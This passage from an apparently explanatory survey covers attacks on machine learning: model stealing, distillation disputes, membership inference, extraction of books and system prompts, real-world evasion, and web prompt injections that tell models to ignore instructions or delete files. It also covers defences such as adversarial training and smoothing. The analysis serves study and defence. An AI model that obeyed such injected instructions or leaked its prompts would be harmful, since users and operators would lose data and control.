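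Attackers therefore usually train a substitute on the target's answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish between a substitute's *accuracy*, how often it is right, and its *fidelity*, how often it agrees with the target. If the target and substitute each classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly but have no errors in common, the substitute has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 80%. An attacker who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while one who wants to practise evasion on the substitute needs fidelity.

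Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, almost half of them about image classifiers. Few of the attacks on image classifiers can be compared, because the attackers start with different data and see different outputs. For instance, an attacker who already has photographs like those in the training set has a much easier job than one who has none.

Researchers have recovered exact parameters from commercial language models, but only from the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects a few thousand sets of scores can count these ways and so learn the model's width, which is the length of the list. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and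 colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The attack needs detailed information about token scores, which a provider can withhold.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts as legitimate. The same statement accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

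Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is useful for copying a model because the new model can learn each step as well as the result. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent that month to a committee of the US House of Representatives, making similar accusations against DeepSeek.

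The reported numbers have since grown. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds that each request contained the same instruction, which made Claude show its reasoning, and that Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic also said Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers.

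US security agencies supported the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. At least some of its details are wrong, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

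Critics dispute both the facts and the word "attack". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, an AI company on Anthropic's September list of offenders. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. China's government has also rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. That is a reasonable complaint about double standards, but it doesn't affect whether the copying took place.

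Outsiders can't settle the factual question because Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and similar evidence that it hasn't published in full. Even an exact count of exchanges wouldn't show how much of a rival model's ability came from Claude, because the rivals also have their own data and research.

The copying is also hard to stop. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its customers include students and programmers, and some resellers cover their costs by selling logs of these customers' conversations to Chinese AI developers. A developer who buys the logs doesn't need an Anthropic account, so Anthropic has no account to block. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but honest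 customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

### When a model gives away its examples

Some classical models contain training examples, so anyone who recovers the model gets the examples too. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by comparing it with stored examples. They solved for the parameters of a model that stored 20 handwritten digits and recovered recognisable images of them. An ordinary logistic regression stores only its weights, which summarise all the examples together.

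In *model inversion*, the attacker searches for an input that a model assigns to a chosen class with the highest probability. This can reveal a face when each class is one person. Fredrikson and colleagues used it on a face recogniser trained on 40 people and obtained recognisable pictures with about 20,600 queries per person. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the recogniser with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer, using about a twentieth as many queries in total. For a class such as "stop sign", the same search would at best produce a typical stop sign, which reveals nothing private.

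### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference has a narrower aim, to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, but it can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. This fails when some records are harder to predict than others. A common legal phrase may have a low loss in a model that never saw the document, while an unusual poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

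A stronger attack compares the target model with other models, some trained on the record and some not. Suppose the loss on the poem is about 3.9 in models trained on it and 4.4 in models that weren't. If the target's loss is 4.0, the poem was probably in its training data, even though 4.0 is far above any threshold that would suit the legal phrase. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) estimates how probable the target's result is in each group and divides one probability by the other.

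An attacker can afford to train a hundred small fraud models for comparison, but not a hundred large language models. Language model training also typically uses each document only once or a few times, among billions of others, so each document changes the model only slightly.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out how well the strong attack could work. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 128 comparison models, AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. Training one model for ten passes raised its AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Model size alone was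 a poor predictor of AUC, which was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

These attacks are also hard to evaluate. Many earlier tests used documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published attacks on several such tests without using the model.

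Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by random selection. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one of each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's own version was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect "without" model.

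For new documents inserted once, comparison with this model gave an AUC of 0.767, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack found only 3.8% of members. In a search through 10,000 documents, 100 of them from the training data, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 99. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source found 31.4% of members, but real attackers don't have such a good comparison model. Attacks that used no comparison model performed about as well as guessing.

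In the experiment, the model also got better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper, so a drop in loss alone is poor evidence that a model trained on a given document.

Evidence that a model trained on particular texts is much stronger for a collection than for a single text. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. A publisher might manage this by comparing its published articles with similar unpublished ones, if it had a suitable comparison model and could see the probabilities the target model gives to each token. Repetition also helps the attack, which began to identify most of the inserted papers at the same 1% false-alarm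 rate when each was inserted between four and eight times.

### Getting a generator to reproduce its training data

A generative model can output its training data, whereas a spam filter can output only a label or a score. To extract a passage from a language model, an attacker typically supplies the beginning and checks whether the model continues with the original words.

Successful membership inference doesn't mean that extraction will work. Of the 1,000 examples that an attack by Hayes and colleagues on a small model rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. For the easiest of these to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens right, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. Training had made the text slightly more predictable to the model, but not nearly enough for the model to reproduce it reliably.

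Famous books are easier to extract than most text because copies and quotations appear all over the web. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of a book, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. These figures show how much a model can retain in favourable conditions, but they would greatly overstate the risk for a private letter that appeared online once.

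Image generators also reproduce pictures that occur many times in their training data. Each generation starts from random noise, so the same caption should give a different picture every time, and nearly identical results suggest that the model has memorised a training image. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used this to search Stable Diffusion for memorised images. They generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and found only about 100 near-copies. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, but a picture of a person can be sensitive even if the generator rarely reproduces it.

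### Secrets in the conversation

System prompts and retrieved files are in the model's input, so the model can repeat them without having memorised anything. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed requests recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. A model may generate a plausible but false prompt, so the attacker can't be sure that a recovered one is genuine, but getting the same wording in several separate conversations is strong evidence that it is.

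As with the discount codes in the travel company's system prompt, a company can simply remove a salary list from the files its assistant searches, whereas a list that the model memorised in training may require retraining or a filter on its answers. For retrieved files, the software can check what the user is allowed to read before it adds anything to the input, so that a clever question has nothing to extract. (A hijacked agent that sends out files its user may read is a separate problem.)

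Text in a conversation can also leak without anyone tricking the model. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed customers' questions on to Claude. These questions sometimes included sensitive information, which therefore reached another company that the customers hadn't chosen.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

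*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ*

Here ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget that shares its symbol, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most *e^ε* times 1% of members, which is 2.7% when ε is 1 and 7.4% when ε is 2. This limit holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how many comparison models they train. When ε is 8, the test could find nearly every member, so calling a model "differentially private" means little unless ε is also given.

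For neural networks, developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise before every update. Both steps discard useful information, particularly about rare cases, and handling each example's gradient separately takes more computation. In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. With ε at 2, it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

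The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in a single sequence is well protected, but a fact repeated across many sequences is not. A hospital that counts each visit as a record gives weaker protection to a patient with ten visits than to a patient with one.

Differential privacy in training doesn't protect the model itself from theft. An attacker can recover a two-input logistic regression with three queries, whether or not its owner added noise during training. The copy keeps the privacy guarantee for the people in the training data, but the model is no longer secret. Differential privacy in training also doesn't cover system prompts or retrieved files, because the model receives them only after training.

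## Which attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often under conditions that favored the attacker. Sometimes they attacked a working product, which proves that the attack can succeed there but not that anyone else has tried it. The public record contains far fewer attacks by criminals, competitors or pranksters.

| Kind of system | Attacks with a real motive | Researchers' tests on live products | Known mainly from experiments |
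|---|---|---|---|
| Email and fraud filters | Reworded spam; millions of emails sent to corrupt Gmail's filter | Evasion of Proofpoint's email protection | Computed changes to loan applications |
| Neural classifiers of files and web pages | Cropped, masked or blurred phishing pages | A misrouted PDF in Gmail; evasion of Cylance's malware detector | Backdoors in malware classifiers |
| Vision systems | Masks, deepfakes and wigs in face checks | False signs shown to two production cars | Lidar spoofing that causes a crash |
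| Generative systems | Crude hidden instructions on websites; the poisoning of Tay | Email, browser and coding agents that leaked data or ran code | Backdoors planted in pretraining |

The columns are easy to mix up. NIST's taxonomy discusses the Proofpoint and Cylance cases under "evasion attacks in the real world", but adds that they were researchers' demonstrations and didn't lead to attacks in the wild.

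### Phishing without gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether anyone outside research uses the gradient methods common in the literature. They found no example in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. They then got data from a security company whose product uses deep learning to recognise phishing sites. The product combines several models to examine a page's appearance and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

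According to NIST, the product had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers saw no sign of optimisation. Such tricks can be enough to evade a detector that recognises a bank's logo and then checks whether the web address belongs to that bank, because a blurred logo may prevent the check. Apruzzese and colleagues' slides give a larger total of about 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these simply looked unlike anything in the training data.

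The 100 pages are good evidence that old tricks can still leave a commercial detector unsure, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones. The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would leave out any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. It is also hard to tell from a finished picture how someone chose the changes, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove how it was done. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but they cited Apruzzese and colleagues, so this isn't a separate finding.

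Attackers may have little use for gradients because the model is only one of several obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, such as floods of test messages, and some of them don't use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict also takes time and draws on several layers, so a spammer gets little feedback about why an attempt failed.

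Criminals also care about how long an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge such attacks by the number of queries, which favors the winning team, but a criminal who wants a page online today might prefer the third-placed team's attack. Research has paid little attention to the time and money that attacks require. Of 88 papers on attacks on machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

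### False faces and real money

ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. People trying to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of someone else.

The 80,000 figure covers only attempts that the company noticed. Nobody knows how many others succeeded, so it doesn't give a success rate, and a better detector would have produced a higher count. Outsiders also had little chance to check the company's figures. CyberScoop reported that ID.me hadn't opened its face recognition to public audit. Vice's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems* traced how the chief executive's estimates of national losses from unemployment fraud rose from $100 billion to $400 billion in press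 reports within a few months. He replied that the lowest figure wasn't a direct quotation and that his estimates had been consistent as more data came in. Even so, the 80,000 attempts make it hard to doubt that fraudsters attack face checks in large numbers.

According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driving licences past ID.me's identity verification as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a case study that appears to cover the same fraud. *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, PromptRiskDB's copy of that case study, lists at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and a higher total of at least $3.4 million paid out.

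The software may have matched the faces correctly in this fraud. A one-to-one check compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the licence. If a forged licence combines a stolen name with the fraudster's own photograph, the two faces match, and even a perfect face recogniser would accept him. The wigs probably helped against a one-to-many check, which looks for the same face under different names. To detect the forgery, an agency would have to compare the licence with the issuing office's records.

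NIST's account also doesn't distinguish deepfakes shown to a camera from those inserted into the video feed without passing through the camera. General identity theft totals can't be used to measure either type, because they include frauds that need only a stolen password or card number.

### Are criminals hijacking AI agents?

Google's threat analysts searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for hidden instructions to AI systems, and they reported no hijacked agents. *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (AI News, April 2026) greatly overstated this research when it reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. SecurityWeek described the work more accurately as a search for attempts.

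Google's analysts searched for familiar injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were designed to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion command unlikely to work and found that most such sites belonged to individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It didn't find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

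Google reported that malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 pages or from 2,500 to 3,300.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves, while comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.8%. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers, which steals nothing but can spoil the output of a program that copies the site. In many of these cases, the writer was trying to protect a website from unwanted visits by AI systems.

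Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models followed instructions in the pages. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

Both studies would miss a careful criminal's injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, but this is partly because they searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. False reasoning written in a model's own style, the most successful strategy in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, needn't contain any of those phrases. A web archive also doesn't contain private email, where someone who wanted one company's data would be more likely to put an injection.

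A serious flaw in a product doesn't show that attackers have used it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists one with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which Microsoft patched with no reported exploitation in the wild. The public evidence therefore shows widespread experimenting and a few crude attempts at harm, but not an established criminal trade. Google expects that to change as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use AI to automate their work.

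### What practitioners have met

Surveys can reveal incidents that companies never publish. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Of these, 17.3% said yes, but only five people described an attack on the machine learning itself. The other descriptions included data breaches, a botnet and intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

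Three of the five described evasion. One involved job applicants adjusting their applications to suit the software. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that these were deliberate. Of the two poisoning cases, one was described only vaguely. In the other, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. Standard threat models tend to assume a different kind of attacker, an outsider who inserts carefully chosen examples.

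Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what a spam and abuse filter would block, then shared the results. This is a manual black-box evasion attack, but the respondent mentioned it only when asked about membership inference. Practitioners may therefore encounter more attacks than they report when asked about them by the names researchers use.

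A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. For 4.1% of them, outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, and for 34.6%, the access needed for black-box evasion. These figures measure access rather than actual attacks, and they exclude outsiders who develop an attack on a similar model and send only the finished input.

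Research also tends to assume query limits that are rare in practice. Eight of the 11 black-box evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of practitioners reported. Far more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.6%) or an unlimited number (15.5%). An attack that needs 500 queries fails against a system that allows 50, and attackers with unlimited queries have little reason to limit how many they use.

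Poisoning research shows a similar mismatch. Of 16 papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but practitioners usually drew either much more or much less of their data from public sources. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, so a backdoor in a downloaded model would be a more realistic threat to them than many published poisoning attacks.

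Both surveys predate the widespread use of agents, and the 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. There is little newer evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to show how common those attacks are.

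### When is a robust model worth its cost?

If most attackers use simple methods, a company may do better to spend its money elsewhere. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that this is true of most companies. They compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *c_n* and *c_a* the costs of a normal error and a successful attack. The expected costs per input are

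*ordinary: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p*

*robust: (1 − A + z)[c_n(1 − p) + c_a p]*

These formulas favour the robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. Setting the costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

*z = c_a p A / [c_a p + c_n(1 − p)]*

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to *z = pA*. In Raff and colleagues' example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. The table extends the example to other attack rates and costs, showing the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in percentage points.

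| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a normal error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, which makes it even harder to justify. A company whose model sorts its own documents usually doesn't need it. They accept that robust training can be worthwhile when an attack costs far more than an honest mistake. For example, a borrower who gets a loan through a lender's error may repay it, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

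The phishing pages and the ID.me frauds support this exception, because they show that attackers target models that protect something valuable and can do damage without advanced methods. Even Gmail's file router, which Nasr and colleagues misled using gradients, may be vulnerable to trial and error.

But a "robust" model may do little to stop attacks like these. Training a face recogniser to resist small pixel changes wouldn't stop a man with a forged licence and a wig. The value of *p* should therefore include only attacks that the robust model would prevent, which may be a small part of the total. Where most attacks are this simple, checking documents, limiting attempts and sending doubtful cases to a person may prevent more losses than a robust model would.

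Sophisticated attacks could become more common if they took less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that optimising an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable mark in common. Coding agents can now do much of this kind of engineering, so what attackers did in 2022 may not predict what they will do next.

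### What incident collections leave out

We can't tell from collections of incidents how common each attack is. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of them, with counts updated to July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries, while MITRE ATLAS had 31 case studies. Many entries in the broader collections involve an unethical or faulty use of AI with no attacker. Most collections also rely on press articles and other public sources instead of reports from the organisations affected.

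Successful evasion often goes unreported. If a spam filter passes a spam message as harmless, it logs an ordinary delivery. The recipient may delete the message or lose money to it, but rarely learns why the filter failed. A company that does find out may choose not to disclose it. The number of cases ATLAS lists for an attack may therefore reflect how well the attack is detected rather than how often it happens, so a category with no cases doesn't show that the attack is rare.

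New products also attract more attention. Security firms look for flaws in AI agents because companies pay for such reports and journalists write about them, while another reworded spam message attracts little interest. Raw counts of reports could therefore make agents look more dangerous than spam filters even if criminals attacked the filters far more often.

The totals also depend on what counts as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and they record vulnerabilities separately. This rule would normally exclude an attempt that ID.me blocked or a harmless demonstration on a live agent. Their scheme has become the basis for a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body. The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to report serious incidents. As more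 organisations report their cases, the number of recorded attacks will probably rise even if the actual number stays the same.

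## Why do defences against hostile inputs not carry over?

A defence against hostile inputs depends on assumptions about the attacker, for example that the attacker can make only small changes to an input. A method that protects a photograph classifier may therefore do little for a loan model or an email assistant, where those assumptions are false.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, works best if the developer can define what an attacker may change and can find something close to the worst such change. Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as a min-max problem:

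*min_θ E[max_δ L(θ; x + δ, y)]*, with every *|δ_i| ≤ ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *E* for the average over the training examples. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the change *δ* within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's, to choose parameters that keep even this worst loss low. For an image network, training alternates between the two:

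1. Run projected gradient descent on a batch of photographs to find changes that fool the current network.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.
3. Attack the updated network with the next batch, and repeat.

With ten attack steps per batch, training needs about 11 gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one.

Decision trees need a different robust training method because they have no gradients, but the worst case at a single threshold is easy to work out. Suppose a fraud model splits payments at 900 euros and an attacker can shift an amount by up to 20 euros. Any fraudulent payment between 880 and 920 euros can end up on either side. Robust training counts each of these payments as landing on the wrong side, so it may set the threshold at 700 euros instead if few payments lie near that amount.

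*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares several such methods. On a public fraud dataset, attacks reduced an ordinary random forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. A forest trained with robust thresholds, called Groot, was 77% accurate without attacks and 76% accurate under attack. It took 2.5 seconds to train, compared with 0.3 seconds for the ordinary forest. A robust form of boosting was 78% accurate with and without attacks, but took 47 minutes to train.

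Tree ensembles are also easier to check, because software can often prove whether any change within the budget would alter their answer. Such exact proofs are generally infeasible for leading neural networks. They can be slow even for trees, and for the two most efficient robust forests they took 10 to 100 times as long as training.

Researchers have studied adversarial training most on photographs. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In its 2020 rankings for the CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary network classified 94.78% correctly without an attack and none under attack. The best hardened network classified 65.87% correctly under attack.

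*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 hardened models, the newest of which dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
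| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 result therefore rose by about nine percentage points after 2020, but tiny changes still defeat the model on about a quarter of the photographs. Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared hardened and ordinary models of the same design, hardening lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 14 points on average, depending on the dataset and type of budget.

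Training a traffic-sign camera to resist faint pixel changes is a poor trade-off, because the car would misread more signs every day and someone at the roadside can hardly make such changes. A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a pixel by almost its full range, far beyond a limit of 8/255. A developer can train against simulated stickers instead, but has to guess their size, position and appearance.

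Hardening gave mixed results on the credit models described earlier. For language models, the inner problem of finding the worst-case text has no good solution because the available searches are so unreliable. As Rando and colleagues note, developers therefore mostly train against attacks they already know, so it is unclear how the model will respond to new ones.

### What does a guaranteed distance mean?

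Adversarial training normally comes without a guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where the developer's attack failed. Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee. In the version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each. The network classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common answer.

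Suppose the network would answer "stop sign" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Then "stop sign" remains the most common answer after any change to the photograph that is shorter than

*R = σΦ⁻¹(p)*

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to its point. For *p* = 0.9 the point is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius *R* is about 0.64.

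The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original and altered photographs overlap. If the change *δ* is short compared with σ, most of the noisy pictures are about equally likely to arise from either photograph, so the vote can't shift much. In the worst case, the share falls from *p* to *Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)*, which reaches one half when the length of *δ* equals *R*. This bound holds for any network and any attacker. More noise increases the overlap but also obscures the sign, which tends to lower *p*.

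The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 lets the attacker change one colour value by up to 0.64. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, the same radius allows each to change by only about 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, and a 50 × 50 pixel sticker that shifts each colour value by 0.5 gives about 43, so both fall well outside the radius. The guarantee is sound, but in this example it covers only very faint or very small changes.

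The same formula can be applied to a loan model, but it's unclear what the distance would mean, because one field is in euros, another is in years, and a third counts missed payments. A lender could divide each field by its standard deviation. If that is 20,000 euros for income, a radius of 0.64 covers a false increase of up to 12,800 euros. But the radius also covers changes to the date of birth, which the applicant can't make. The random noise also produces impossible values, such as 1.7 children.

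Categories are harder to handle. Gerlach and colleagues turned them into numbers on a line, so the distances between categories depend on the numbering. If "renter" is 1, "owner" is 2 and "lodger" is 3, a renter is closer to an owner than to a lodger.

They also note that earlier researchers chose budgets for such data arbitrarily. They instead search for the budget at which attacks overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers. This method is systematic, but it measures how fragile a forest is rather than what a fraudster can change. It also wasn't very stable, since the ordinary forest in the final comparison lost most of its correct answers at the budget chosen for the fraud data.

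Text has no natural measure of distance. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every word changes. A developer could measure distance by counting changed words and guarantee that changing any three won't alter a spam filter's classification, but a spammer writes the whole message and can change more than three. Like differential privacy, smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attacker, but only for the quantity used to define it, which here is the number of changed words.

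### Filters and adaptive attackers

A filter leaves the model unchanged and tries to recognise hostile inputs before they reach it. This assumes that hostile inputs look different from honest ones, even when the attacker knows about the filter. (The secret key in Gmail's repaired file router works differently, by making it harder to compute an attack.)

It is most reasonable to expect a filter to tell hostile inputs from honest ones where honest inputs follow rules that an attacker can't easily satisfy. A lender, for example, can recalculate an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and compare the stated income with a payslip. No such rule separates an ordinary photograph from one with slightly altered pixels, so the filter has to be a model that learns the difference from examples, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.

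Researchers learned this repeatedly with images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many defences had only hidden the gradients, which attackers use to work out how to change an image. For example, if software rounds pixel values before they reach the network, a tiny change often has no effect and the measured gradient is zero. The network may be as vulnerable as before, and an attacker can calculate useful gradients on a copy without the rounding.

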